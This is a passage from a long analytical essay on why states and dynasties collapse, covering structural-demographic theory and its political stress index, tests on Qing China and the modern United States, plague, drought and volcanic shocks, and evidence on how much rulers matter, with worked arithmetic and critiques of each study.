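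Goldstone wanted to explain why revolutions and great rebellions cluster in time, as they did in the mid-seventeenth century, when they broke out across Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China. If bankrupt governments, quarrelling elites and popular grievances came and went independently, they would coincide only by chance, and revolutions would be scattered at random. In *Demographic Structural Theory*, Goldstone (2017) recalls finding a possible common cause in population figures, which showed substantial growth in the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion between 1500 and 1900.

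### From population growth to breakdown

The theory starts with a farming society where land is scarce. When the population grows faster than output, more families compete for each plot and more labourers for each job, so rents and food prices rise and real wages fall. People who cannot find land move to towns, where protest is easier to organise and harder to control.

Landowners do well at first because they collect higher rents and pay lower wages. New families grow rich enough to join the elite, and established families have more children who need positions. The number of posts at court, in the bureaucracy and in the army does not grow as fast, so a growing number of educated and ambitious people cannot get one.

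The state meanwhile needs more soldiers and officials and pays higher prices for everything. Its revenue lags because poor peasants have little left to tax and elites resist paying more. Suppose revenue starts 10 percent above spending, but spending grows by 1 percent a year and revenue by half a percent. The surplus disappears after 19 years, and after 50 years the deficit is 17 percent of revenue. Late Roman, Ottoman and Soviet governments all faced gaps of this kind, though for different reasons. In *A review essay on End Times*, Goldstone (2023) quotes his own observation from 1991 that elites have sometimes taxed themselves heavily for the good of the state. They tend to stop when inflation and competition make their own position insecure.

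These pressures make each other more dangerous. Ambitious people without posts can provide leaders and money for an opposition, a discontented population provides followers, and a bankrupt government can neither buy off its opponents nor suppress them. A quarrel within the elite can then turn into civil war or revolution. Reform, conquest or a fall in population may relieve the pressure and allow growth to start again. Turchin and Nefedov think these cycles last two to three centuries. The theory describes what makes a state vulnerable, and its supporters do not claim to predict what will trigger a crisis.

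### The political stress index

Goldstone combined the three pressures into a single index by multiplying them:

PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

PSI is the political stress index, MMP is mass mobilisation potential, EMP is elite mobilisation potential and SFD is state fiscal distress. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, give a version for the modern United States:

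- MMP = (1/*w*) × *u* × *a*, where *w* is the typical wage divided by GDP per head, *u* is the share of the population living in cities and *a* is the share aged 20 to 29.
- EMP = (1/*i*) × (*e*/*s*), where *i* is average elite income divided by GDP per head, *e* is the elite's share of the population and *s* is the number of government posts per head.
- SFD = *d* × (1 − *T*), where *d* is government debt divided by GDP and *T* is the share of people who trust the government.

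An example with invented numbers shows why the index rises faster than its parts. Each factor starts at 1 and grows by 1 percent a year, compounded continuously.

| Years | Each factor | Index | Index if one factor stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.28 | 2.12 | 1.65 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 4.48 | 2.72 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 9.49 | 4.48 |

The index multiplies its factors, so their growth rates add, and it grows by 3 percent a year. After 75 years each factor has roughly doubled, but the index has risen more than ninefold. Goldstone multiplied the factors because he thought the pressures amplify one another. That is plausible, but it is an assumption, and it accounts for much of the steepness of any curve the index produces.

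Turchin assumes that the elite share the output that does not go to workers, so that *i* = (1 − *wL*)/*e*, where *L* is the share of the population that works. Suppose *L* is one half, *w* is 1.2 and the elite are 1 percent of the population. The elite then receive 40 percent of output, and each member's income is 40 times the average. If *w* falls to 1.0 while the elite grow to 1.1 percent, each member's income rises to about 45 times the average. If *w* then falls to 0.8 and the elite grow to 2 percent, each member's income drops to 30 times the average, even though the elite's total share of output has risen to 60 percent. If posts per head stay the same, elite mobilisation potential hardly changes in the first stage but ends at 2.7 times its original level.

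### The fall of the Qing

The most detailed recent test on an empire is *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (2023), by Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, including Turchin. China's population grew from about 125 million in 1700 to over 400 million in 1850, while the area of farmland barely changed. Competition for office increased. The share of candidates who passed the metropolitan examination, one of the last steps towards the highest degree, fell from 6.2 percent in 1691 to 3.5 percent in 1850.

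The government was short of money, but it was committed to light taxes and had no modern banking system to borrow from, so it sold more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850. The sales raised revenue but made matters worse by adding to the number of people who expected a post. Hong Xiuquan, who had failed the examinations four times, led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, and many of his lieutenants had failed too. More than 20 million people died, and the dynasty spent over 290 million taels of silver suppressing the rebellion.

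To calculate the index, Orlandi and colleagues measured popular distress by the scarcity of farmland per head, elite competition by the scarcity of top degrees per head, and fiscal distress by the deficit as a share of revenue. Across 28 decades, the index accounted for about half of the variation in internal war, and a high value in one decade predicted more war in the next. Droughts, famines and foreign wars were not significantly related to internal war.

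The test is weaker than these results suggest. Farmland and the number of top degrees changed much less than the population did, so the first two factors both largely track population, and their product is roughly population squared. This makes it hard to distinguish elite competition from crowding. Orlandi and colleagues used degrees per head because they had no yearly counts of candidates, and they assumed that the number of candidates grew with the population. They also filled gaps in the record with a smoothing method that can draw on later years as well as earlier ones, which makes it harder to tell what came first. Fiscal distress is partly a result of unrest, since fighting rebels was one of the state's largest costs. The regression partly accounts for this by including the previous decade's wars.

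The index also peaked in the 1840s, some 60 years before the dynasty fell. By 1890 the examination pass rate had recovered to 5.5 percent, and the court had created new posts. Orlandi and colleagues argue that this relief came too late, and they blame much of the final collapse on military leaders who kept state revenues for themselves and on new foreign challengers. The theory therefore explains the great rebellions better than it explains the end of the dynasty.

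### A simulated Old World

James Bennett's *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates Europe, Asia and North Africa from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. In the model, farming states conquer neighbouring regions, and a class of warriors lives on 5 percent of what each region can support. While a state is expanding, conquest provides places for new warriors. Once rivals or distance stop the expansion, the warriors keep multiplying. When they fill 85 percent of the places in any region, the state splits and its halves fight a civil war.

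Across 32 standard runs, about 30 percent of states ended through this kind of collapse, and neighbours annexed the rest. All of the largest empires collapsed from within, because few rivals were strong enough to conquer them. Ciliberti inferred the opposite, that large empires usually ended through rare outside events.

The simulation also suggests that a first state might outlast its successors because it starts with a smaller warrior class. Bennett's warriors increase by up to 1.35 percent a year, slowing as places fill up. Ignoring conquest and migration, a warrior class that starts at 0.7 percent of capacity takes about 500 years to reach the threshold, while one that starts at 28 percent takes about 200. States that emerge from a civil war inherit a large warrior class.

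Bennett's model reproduces 73 percent of the variation in where large states appeared over the whole period, but this is only indirect evidence about why they ended. He wrote the civil-war threshold into the model and set several other values to match the historical record. The simulation shows that elite overproduction could have ended the largest empires, but a different rule for internal collapse might fit the map equally well. Bennett also made every state equally competent and used random choices to represent its leaders' talents and mistakes. The model therefore cannot show whether better rulers would have avoided the crisis.

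### The forecast for 2020

In 2010 Turchin predicted in the journal *Nature* that instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the following decade. Unrest had been declining in both, so he was predicting a reversal. Turchin and Korotayev later judged the forecast accurate. Using a database of news reports that ran to 2018, they found that both demonstrations and riots had increased about tenfold in the United States since 2010, with a similar pattern in Britain. The US protests of 2020 and the storming of the Capitol in January 2021 happened after they had finished the analysis.

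The predicted direction was correct, but that does not establish the cause. Turchin did not publish the details of the American model until 2013. Similar increases occurred at the same time in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had built a full model. A shock common to all five countries, such as the 2008 financial crisis, might therefore explain much of the timing. Most of the new events were also peaceful demonstrations, which are much less severe than the collapse of a state.

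*The structural-demographic theory revisited* (Georgescu, 2023) raises a more serious objection, which is that Turchin and Korotayev never measured the number or income of the American elite but calculated both from the relative wage, using formulas like the one above. Georgescu used census data instead, counting households with incomes above $150,000 as the elite and measuring elite income by the share of income going to the richest fifth. The index then stayed flat, because elite incomes rose instead of falling. The paper also cites research attributing 63 percent of the variation in American wages between 1980 and 2016 to automation and only about 11 percent to the supply of labour, which the theory holds responsible for falling relative wages.

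Georgescu's measures have problems too. A fifth of all households is a very broad elite, and many people with high incomes do not want political office. But the objection to calculating the number of elites still holds, because a forecast cannot confirm that elite overproduction caused unrest if nobody counted the elites. Georgescu accepts that the theory has support for pre-industrial societies, which include most of the empires in question.

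A newer study may provide a better test. In *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*, Orlandi and Turchin (2025) project the index for Japan to 2050 under several policies and plan to check the results after ten years. Because they have already published their measures, they will find it harder to choose favourable ones afterwards.

### Who counts as elite, and how many cases there are

The meaning of "elite" varies between tests, from candidates for the top degrees in Qing China to warriors in Bennett's simulation and whoever shares the surplus in the American model. Some variation is reasonable, because different societies reward different things, but a researcher who already knows when a crisis came can probably find some ambitious group that had been growing. In the American data, for example, the number of households above $150,000 rose for three decades, while the number of law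 students relative to the population held steady until 2009 and then fell.

The theory's supporters have answered part of this criticism. Orlandi and colleagues report that replacing farmland with real wages makes little difference to the Qing results, though this check does not cover their measure of elites. Turchin and Korotayev concede that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he used some of the same data to build the theory. But they say researchers have since tested the theory on new data, and they list about twenty crises, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. They admit that modern cases are not truly independent, because events in one country affect others.

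A list of crises also cannot show how often high stress passed without a breakdown. Goldstone did look at quiet periods, and he reports that population growth was close to zero in Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China from about 1450 to 1550 and from 1660 to 1760, when major revolts were rare. But the figures in the Qing study show China's population rising from 125 million in 1700 to 200 million in 1766, during a century of internal peace. Supporters can answer that output was still keeping up with population for much of that time, but that would mean population growth alone is not the warning sign.

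When Goldstone first proposed the idea, Theda Skocpol, a leading scholar of revolutions, told him that people are not passive animals who rebel under population pressure. His theory gives elites the central role in organising revolt, so it does not depend on people behaving that way. He also rejects the charge that he leaves out culture, because he thinks competing ideologies decide what kind of state follows a breakdown. He attributes much of historians' resistance to the failure of earlier grand theories, such as Marxism, but acknowledges that he is far from a neutral judge of Turchin's work.

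### Room for choice

According to Goldstone, about three-quarters of past societies that showed the full pattern ended in revolution, civil war or other violent breakdown. The rest escaped, some through reform. *CRISES AVERTED* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) examines several such societies to find the decisions that helped them. One likely example is Russia, where Alexander II persuaded the nobility to accept the end of serfdom in the 1860s. The reform held off revolution for about a generation, but population pressure returned and the old regime fell in 1917. In the replacement test, then, the build-up of pressure looks mostly structural, while the date and violence of the crisis depend more on who rules and whether the elite stay united.

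This can happen only if the ruler depends on human elites. The Qing court could not collect taxes or judge disputes without its scholar-officials, and after the rebellions it also needed its generals. The elite must also be able to grow, through children or new recruits, and its members must compete for a limited number of posts. Creating more posts helps only until the number of candidates catches up, and it helps even less if people want rank, which loses its value when too many hold it. In a state without such elites, population growth could still bring hunger, riots and deficits, but the discontented would lack the trained and well-connected leaders who, in this theory, turn unrest into civil war.

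## Pandemics, climate shocks and other disasters

The pressures that Goldstone and Turchin describe build up over generations, but an epidemic, a drought or a volcanic eruption can hit a state within a single season. Such shocks do not fit neatly into either the structural or the contingent category. An eruption resembles a structural cause because it would happen whoever ruled. But its timing is unrelated to politics, and the same eruption thirty years earlier might have struck a richer and more united state. A shock is therefore best treated as a contingent trigger whose effect depends on how vulnerable the state already is.

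Vulnerability also determines how rare a shock must be to bring down a state. If a 1-in-20-year drought would do so, the state has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a century. If only a 1-in-200-year drought would, its chance in the same climate is about 61 percent (0.995¹⁰⁰).

Eruptions are better than epidemics for testing cause and effect, because nothing people do affects when a volcano erupts. Disease travels with merchants and armies, so an empire's trade and wars partly determine when an epidemic arrives and how far it spreads.

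### How a disaster weakens a state

*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* describes the usual sequence of effects from the plague that reached the eastern Roman Empire in 541. Deaths reduced the workforce, farms produced less and food ran short. Trade collapsed, tax revenue fell with the population, and the lack of money led to a military crisis.

When people die, tax revenue falls, but many of the state's costs do not. Suppose a state collects 100 in taxes and spends 90, mostly on soldiers guarding a frontier that is just as long after an epidemic as before. If a quarter of the taxpayers die, revenue drops to 75. The state then has to cut its spending by a sixth or take a fifth more from each survivor, and it has fewer young men to recruit.

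A drought destroys food but leaves just as many people to feed. In 15 Minute History's *Climate Change and World History*, the historian Sam White says that as a drought goes on, poor peasants eat their reserve grain, then perhaps the seed for next year's crop, and sell what they can. When nothing is left, they have to leave, starve or turn to banditry. Migrants crowd into towns, and the government collects no tax from the farms they abandon. If it is at war, it may demand more from those who stay, which drives more of them away.

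An epidemic can eventually make popular revolt less likely by relieving some of the pressure that, according to structural-demographic theory, causes it. Survivors have more land each and employers compete for workers, so real wages rise, as they did after the Black Death. But landowners lose some of what labourers gain, and the state still has fewer taxpayers, which can leave it less able to fight.

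### Plague in the Roman world

In *The Fate of Rome* (2017), the best-known recent attempt to explain an empire's fall by its environment, the historian Kyle Harper argued that pandemic disease and a changing climate together brought Rome down. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *How the Environment Topples Empires* called the book ambitious and convincing. In a three-part reply from 2018, *Plagues, climate change, and the end of an empire*, Haldon, Elton and colleagues agreed that historians should take the environment into account, but accused Harper of oversimplifying the evidence on the Antonine plague of the second century and ignoring a major controversy about it. In the third part, they complained that his chapter on the Justinianic plague of the sixth century relied more on rhetoric than evidence, and that he mostly left human choices out of his account.

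*Comparative SIR/SEIR modeling of the Antonine Plague in Rome* explains that the plague is controversial because ancient writers left so few numbers. The physician Galen reported many deaths in the army at Aquileia and the loss of almost all his household slaves. The historian Cassius Dio wrote that around 189, 2,000 people often died in Rome in a single day. If the city had a million inhabitants and 4 percent died in a normal year, the usual toll was about 110 a day, so Dio's figure is roughly 18 times normal. But he did not say how many such days there were, and the deaths would have amounted to 1 percent of the city after five of them or 10 percent after fifty. The western empire lasted about three centuries after the epidemic began, so the plague can at most have weakened it.

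The Justinianic plague began in 541, too late to explain the end of the western empire in 476. It struck while the emperor Justinian was trying to restore Roman power from Constantinople, and outbreaks recurred until about 750. *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* describes a "maximalist" school, which holds that the plague killed between a quarter and half of the eastern empire's people, or 15 to 100 million. Another estimate, of 5.6 million deaths at a mortality of 20 percent, implies that the empire had only 28 million people. If that is even roughly right, the figure of 100 million must include deaths outside the empire. But the lower estimate is also questionable, because it applies the death rate of crowded Constantinople to the whole empire.

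Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *The Justinianic Plague*, argued that the maximalists rely on a small share of the surviving texts. Mordechai (2020), in *Did the Justinianic Plague kill millions of people in antiquity?*, explains how the team checked this. They rated the ancient descriptions of 18 waves of plague by the detail given on symptoms, and counted the words each writer spent on the disease. Most wrote very little. They then looked for a change around 541 in evidence that could reveal a sudden loss of population:

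- The numbers of inscriptions, Egyptian papyri and coins stayed much the same.
- Graves holding several bodies became more common, but the increase began well before the plague.
- Cereal pollen in lake sediments did not change, which suggests that farming continued as before.

The team concluded that some cities had major outbreaks but that the effect on the empire's total population was inconsequential.

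Some of this evidence might not show a disaster even if one occurred, because survivors can replace dead scribes and old coins stay in circulation when their owners die. The pollen evidence is harder to dismiss, because pollen does show the effects of the Black Death. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* used 1,634 pollen samples from 261 sites and independently confirmed that plague's devastating toll. But it also found that mortality varied greatly between regions, so uneven effects in the sixth century would be compatible with a very high total death toll.

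Peter Sarris, a Cambridge historian, answered the sceptics in *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'*. According to the University of Cambridge, he argues that counting words is a poor way to judge what mattered to ancient authors. The historian Procopius interrupted a long military narrative to describe the plague, and Sarris gives that interruption more weight than the length of the passage. Sarris also interprets Justinian's laws differently from the sceptics. In March 542 Justinian issued emergency rules to support bankers, and in 544 he tried to control prices and wages because workers were exploiting a labour shortage. The government also issued lighter gold coins, the first such reduction since it introduced the currency in the fourth century.

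The wage law is the most persuasive of these, since workers can rarely raise their pay unless labour is scarce. But a law made in Constantinople is weak evidence of how many people died in distant provinces, and the cost of Justinian's wars could also explain the lighter coins. The sceptics argue in *Plague, paleogenetics, and the boundaries of the discipline of history* that his building programme, religious policies and military campaigns all continued. Sarris replies that a state can survive a real challenge. Both sides could be right about the state, which may have lost many taxpayers and still had enough money and authority to carry on.

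### What the Jerash grave adds

DNA from a mass grave at Jerash, in modern Jordan, strengthens the case that plague struck the eastern empire hard in at least one place. Adapa, Hendrix and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic*, studied teeth from a disused chariot stadium where townspeople had buried about 150 adults and 80 children. They found the plague bacterium in all five people whose DNA they sequenced. The five genomes were nearly identical, which suggests a single fast outbreak. Jerash is only 330 kilometres from the Egyptian port where the first reports placed the pandemic, while earlier genetic evidence of it came from western and central Europe, thousands of kilometres from the port.

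The University of South Florida's *USF team publishes new paper on human impact of ancient scourge* reports the same team's later finding that the bodies went into the grave within days. The find also weakens the argument from silence, because it shows that a town could suffer a deadly outbreak that no surviving writer recorded. Nautilus' *A Closer Look at an Elusive Ancient Plague* notes that surviving accounts of the plague do not mention Jerash.

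None of this gives a death toll for the empire, or even for Jerash. Smithsonian magazine's *Dead Bodies Filled a Mass Grave When the First Plague Pandemic Struck* states that about half of the city's 20,000 people died, but gives no source. The 230 bodies in the grave are just over 1 percent of 20,000, though there may be other graves. Adapa and colleagues date the burials to about 550–660, so the outbreak may have come after the epidemic of 541–544. Before the Jerash results appeared, Hendrik Poinar, a geneticist on the sceptical team, warned in Princeton University's *Maybe the first plague wasn’t that bad, say researchers* (2019) that finding the bacterium "does not in itself mean catastrophe".

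### Volcanoes and Chinese dynasties

Showing whether shocks regularly bring states down takes more than one disputed plague. In *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes*, Gao, Ludlow and colleagues (2021) looked for a link between volcanic eruptions and the collapse of 68 Chinese and neighbouring dynasties in the first two millennia CE. Large eruptions throw sulphur high into the atmosphere, which cools the summer and can weaken the monsoon, so crops can face cold and drought together. Some of the sulphur settles in polar ice, where annual layers show the date and approximate size of each eruption. The ice cores showed 156 eruptions large enough to affect the climate.

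For each collapse, Gao and colleagues counted eruptions from ten years before it to two years after. The two years after allow for dating errors. Of the 68 collapses, 62 had at least one eruption in this 13-year window.

Chance could account for much of that number, because eruptions were frequent. If 156 eruptions were scattered at random over about 1,915 years, an average window would contain 1.06 of them, and 65 percent of windows (1 − exp(−1.06)) would contain at least one. About 44 of the 68 collapses would then have an eruption nearby. To test whether chance could explain the full number, Gao and colleagues moved the collapses to random dates 10,000 times and counted again. The real dates had significantly more eruptions near them (p = 0.0005). Eruptions 11 to 25 years before a collapse were not significantly linked to it.

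However, many of the collapses were not independent. The Min and Later Jin dynasties fell in 945 and 946, so the same eruption could count towards both. Treating such dates as independent overstates the evidence. Some of the collapses were also fairly orderly changes of dynasty that left the same bureaucracy in place.

Gao and colleagues used the number of wars each year to measure the strain that dynasties were already under, and had this figure for 25 collapses after 850. The study's most useful result is that dynasties that fell after little volcanic activity had usually been through a great deal of war, while those that fell after stronger activity had often been more peaceful. The correlation between volcanic activity and warfare before a collapse was −0.41, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The Yuan dynasty fell in 1368 with no eruption nearby but after more warfare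 than any of the others. The Western Liao fell in 1211 after a large eruption and relatively little war. The Ming had faced both volcanic activity and warfare when they fell in 1644.

This is the pattern to expect if war and climate both push a dynasty towards the same breaking point. A small eruption can be enough to bring down a state that war has already weakened, whereas a peaceful state would need a much larger one to collapse. The same correlation would appear if the effects of war and climate added up, so it does not show that each makes the other worse. In years without a collapse, the correlation was close to zero, so eruptions do not seem to have regularly caused wars. That agrees with the Qing study by Orlandi and colleagues, which found no significant link between droughts or famines and internal war.

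No Chinese dynasty fell soon after the eruptions of 626, 1257, 1600 and 1815, which were among the most powerful of the past two thousand years. Beliefs, as well as food supplies, may have affected whether a dynasty survived an eruption. Under the doctrine of the mandate of heaven, a ruler who failed his people lost the divine right to govern, and rebels could cite bad harvests and a darkened sun as signs that he had lost it. The doctrine also gave a successful rebel a claim to rule, which may help explain why warfare usually decreased soon after a dynasty collapsed.

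### Drought and revolt in Anatolia

Statistics on 68 dynasties can show that shocks and collapses tend to coincide, but not what happened in between. *The climate of rebellion in the early modern Ottoman Empire* (White, 2011) examines one case in detail. Tree-ring data show that the Ottoman lands had their longest drought in six centuries between 1591 and 1595. The Celali rebellion, a vast rural revolt in Anatolia, broke out in 1596. In the book's preface, White (2012) recalls thinking that this had to be more than a coincidence, but he found the path from climate to crisis "more complicated" than he had imagined.

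Severe winters and droughts had strained the food supply of a growing population since the 1560s. The long drought then brought famine to the drier provinces. White thinks two further events, which he calls contingent, turned the famine into a political crisis. In 1593 the empire entered a war with the Habsburgs that lasted more than a decade and required heavy taxes and supplies. Disease also spread among sheep and cattle, killing 90 to 95 percent of them in some places. The army still needed meat, so the government demanded ever more livestock from people who had hardly any left. White traces the outbreak of the rebellion to one particularly large order for sheep.

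The order for sheep is valuable evidence because it links the weather to the revolt through a recorded government decision. White also checked the timing against Venetian ambassadors' reports and Ottoman and European chronicles. But he began with a coincidence and then looked for the connection, so the case cannot show how often severe droughts pass without a revolt. His account leaves a large role for the government. Another sultan would have faced the same drought, but he might have avoided the war, made peace sooner or taken fewer animals from the worst-hit provinces.

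The rebellion ended more than a century of expansion, and White attributes millions of deaths to the crisis. Extreme weather returned in the 1600s, and *Climate and Crisis in the Seventeenth Century* (2012), a later chapter of his book, counts five sultans deposed by about 1710. Yet the empire lasted until 1922.

### States that outlived the Black Death

The Black Death suggests that mass mortality does not destroy states by itself. It killed perhaps half the population of Europe and western Asia within about five years, as large a share as the highest estimates for the plague in Justinian's empire. England and France both survived and continued their war. The Mamluk sultans kept control of Egypt until 1517. The Ottomans, who then ruled a small principality in Anatolia, began their conquests in Europe in the 1350s. The eastern Roman Empire had lasted nine centuries after plague arrived in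 541.

One likely reason is that the plague struck rivals too. If two hostile kingdoms each lose a third of their people, their relative size stays the same. A shock is more dangerous when it hits one state much harder than its enemies, or when it comes during an expensive war, as in Anatolia. Medieval kingdoms also had few permanent soldiers to pay, so a fall in revenue may have threatened them less than it threatened an empire with a large standing army. But England's government still imposed wage controls much like Justinian's, and it faced a major revolt in 1381.

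Shocks can bring down a state only if it depends on finite resources and on an environment its ruler does not control. A capable government can help the state survive larger shocks, for example by storing grain, moving food between regions and cutting taxes after a bad harvest. Chinese dynasties did all of these things, but Gao and colleagues conclude that the measures could not always offset several bad years. An AI ruler would also depend on resources, including electricity and machinery. A shock can weaken a state even if its ruler survives. Justinian recovered from the plague but still had to govern an empire short of workers and money.

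## Ruler error and what rulers are told

The damage a drought or an epidemic does to a state depends partly on how its ruler responds. Historians have long disagreed about how much rulers matter. Thomas Carlyle thought the history of the world was "but the biography of great men", while Tolstoy called leaders "history's slaves". Comparing good reigns with bad ones cannot settle the dispute, because prosperity may help keep a leader in office as well as result from good leadership. Coups, for example, are less likely when the economy is growing.

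### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this problem by studying natural experiments like the death of King Alexander of Greece, in which illness or an accident removed a leader. In their data on 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, 105 national leaders died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, which a political or economic crisis might have provoked, and had enough data to study 57 of the other deaths. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death and the five years after.

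The death of a good leader should lower growth and the death of a bad one should raise it, so the average change could be zero even if leaders matter a great deal. It was in fact very close to zero. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes were unusually large in either direction, using the statistic

J = (1/Z) × Σ (POST − PRE)² / (2σ²/T).

PRE and POST are average growth before and after a death, Z is the number of deaths, T is five years and σ² is the normal year-to-year variance of growth in that country. The term 2σ²/T is the variance expected by chance in the difference between two five-year averages. If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1. J was 1.31 for all 57 deaths, 1.62 for the 29 autocrats and 1.00 for the 22 democratic leaders.

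The excess of J over 1 gives the size of the effect. If each leader's quality is unrelated to the next leader's, a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about 84 percent of leaders) adds σ × √((J − 1)/T) to annual growth. With σ at 6 percentage points, that is 6 × √(0.312/5), or about 1.5 points a year. For autocrats, the figure is 2.1 points. In the earlier example of a leading state whose rival grows 3 points faster, such an autocrat would close most of the growth gap, but only during his own reign.

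China and Mozambique are two of the most dramatic cases. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Among autocrats, the effect was strong, but it appeared only where there were no political parties.

The method passed two checks. Growth did not predict when leaders would die, and Jones and Olken found no unusual changes when they pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier. But the sample is small, and the overall result was borderline significant in one test (p = 0.057) and clearer in another (p = 0.017). The contrast between autocrats and democrats is less certain than it looks, because chance alone would produce a gap in J that large about one time in eight even if leaders had no effect anywhere.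 Jones and Olken's 2003 draft reported that growth improved substantially after autocrats died. In the 2005 version, the average improvement was only 0.4 points and did not differ significantly from the change after democrats died.

Jones and Olken also found no effect on wars, though wars are rare enough that 57 deaths might be too few to detect one. The leaders who died were eight years older than the typical leader, so the results may not apply to younger leaders.

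Even if leaders matter in general, it is hard to tell which ones did. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth. Jones and Olken's figures suggest that luck obscures leaders' effects. If growth varies by 6 points from year to year, a five-year average varies by 6/√5, or 2.7 points, through luck alone. Leaders' quality varies by only 1.5 points, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variance (1.5² out of 1.5² + 2.7²). If a country grows 4 points faster than expected for five years, the best estimate is that its leader contributed about 1 point.

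### Inbred monarchs

Jones and Olken had to infer a leader's quality from growth, and the choice of a successor was not random. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, avoided both problems by studying 339 European reigns between about 1000 and 1800. They started from the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who in 1913 graded monarchs as capable, incapable or in between, and graded the condition of their states in the same way. The two grades were correlated, but Woods might have graded a king higher because his kingdom did well.

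Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore needed something that affected a monarch's ability but had no other connection with the state's fortunes, and they chose inbreeding. Kings inherited their thrones whatever their ability, and royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing the risks. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability, in percent, that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 for the child of first cousins and 25 for the child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, had a coefficient of 25.36 because his earlier ancestors had also married relatives. He could not walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, who became king in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9 and was one of the most successful rulers of his time.

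A one-standard-deviation increase in inbreeding lowered a monarch's ability by 0.314 standard deviations and the state's performance by 0.253. If inbreeding affects the state only through the monarch's ability, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability raises performance by 0.253/0.314, or about 0.8 standard deviations. The same method gives the effects on territory and urban population, which do not depend on Woods's opinion of how a state was doing.

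| Outcome during a reign | One standard deviation more inbreeding | One standard deviation more ability |
|---|---|---|
| Woods's grade for the state | −0.25 standard deviations | +0.8 standard deviations |
| Territory | −5 percent | +16 percent |
| Urban population | −4 percent | +14 percent |

Ottinger and Voigtländer offer a rough version of the replacement test. Spain lost 7 percent of its European territory between 1500 and 1790. They estimate that it would have gained 58 percent if its rulers had been only as inbred as Prussia's, who were much less so. That figure compounds a small gain over twelve reigns and assumes that no neighbour would have stopped the expansion, so it shows the size of the estimated effect but is not a plausible history of Spain.

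A monarch's ability made almost no difference to territory or urban population when his authority was substantially limited. In England, the link between ability and performance disappeared after 1600, as Parliament grew stronger.

The most serious objection is that inbreeding could be connected with a state's fortunes in some other way. A dynasty in trouble might have married relatives to secure alliances, then left both an inbred heir and a weak state. To test this, Ottinger and Voigtländer excluded the inbreeding that came from the parents' close relationship and used only the part hidden further back in the family tree. The results barely changed. Inbreeding could also have harmed rulers' temperament or health. An exploratory analysis attributed about three-quarters of the effect to intelligence, but all these traits are hard to measure in people who died centuries ago.

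Woods believed that marriage between royal relatives produced better rulers, so any bias he had should have hidden the harm done by inbreeding, not exaggerated it. The finding about parliaments is statistically weaker, because inbreeding was a poor predictor once the calculation had to separate constrained from unconstrained rulers. A simpler comparison of inbreeding with territory gave the same pattern, but states with strong parliaments may also have differed in other ways that protected them from bad kings.

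The effect came mostly from the most inbred 30 percent of monarchs, so the study is better evidence that impaired rulers do harm than that brilliant ones do exceptional good. Like Jones and Olken's work, it measures how a state fared over years or decades, not whether the state survived.

### Three kinds of error

Rulers can harm their states in three ways. The first is by reasoning badly from good information, which probably becomes more common as judgement declines with age. Ottinger and Voigtländer's evidence mainly concerns this kind of error. The abler monarchs in their study fought fewer foreign wars and won a larger share of their battles, as one would expect if they judged their chances well.

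A ruler may also reason well from bad information. Or he may competently pursue an aim that harms the state. Jones and Olken mention that Ayatollah Khomeini treated Iran's war with Iraq as a strictly religious matter, which is said to have prevented peace negotiations for years. Someone who shared his aims might not call that an error.

Any of the three can produce the same disastrous policy, and a fall in growth does not show which one did. Historians face this difficulty with Gorbachev's decisions, for example.

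### Why rulers hear so little of the truth

Bad information is a particular danger for rulers whom people fear. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe 2012, first published in 1998) points out that a dictator cannot use force or bribery to find out what his subjects really think of him. The more severely he punishes criticism, the less he can learn from praise. Officials have the same reason to hide failures, since whoever reports a bad harvest or a lost battle may be blamed for it.

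The economist Timur Kuran calls the public side of this problem preference falsification, meaning that people express views they do not hold because telling the truth seems dangerous. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argued that people who dislike a government hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak. A small increase in the opposition's apparent size can then bring down a government that seemed unshakeable.

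Suppose ten people all dislike the government, and each will protest only if enough others are already protesting. One needs nobody else, two need 2 others, and the remaining seven need 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first person protests, and nobody joins. Now suppose one of the two who needed 2 others becomes slightly braver and needs only 1. That person joins, which makes two protesters. That is enough for the other person who needed 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. In either case, the ruler would have seen one protester the day before.

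Opponents can be as badly informed as rulers. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran recalls that only weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution. In such cases nobody knows how many people would join a revolt, so nobody is keeping the truth from the ruler.

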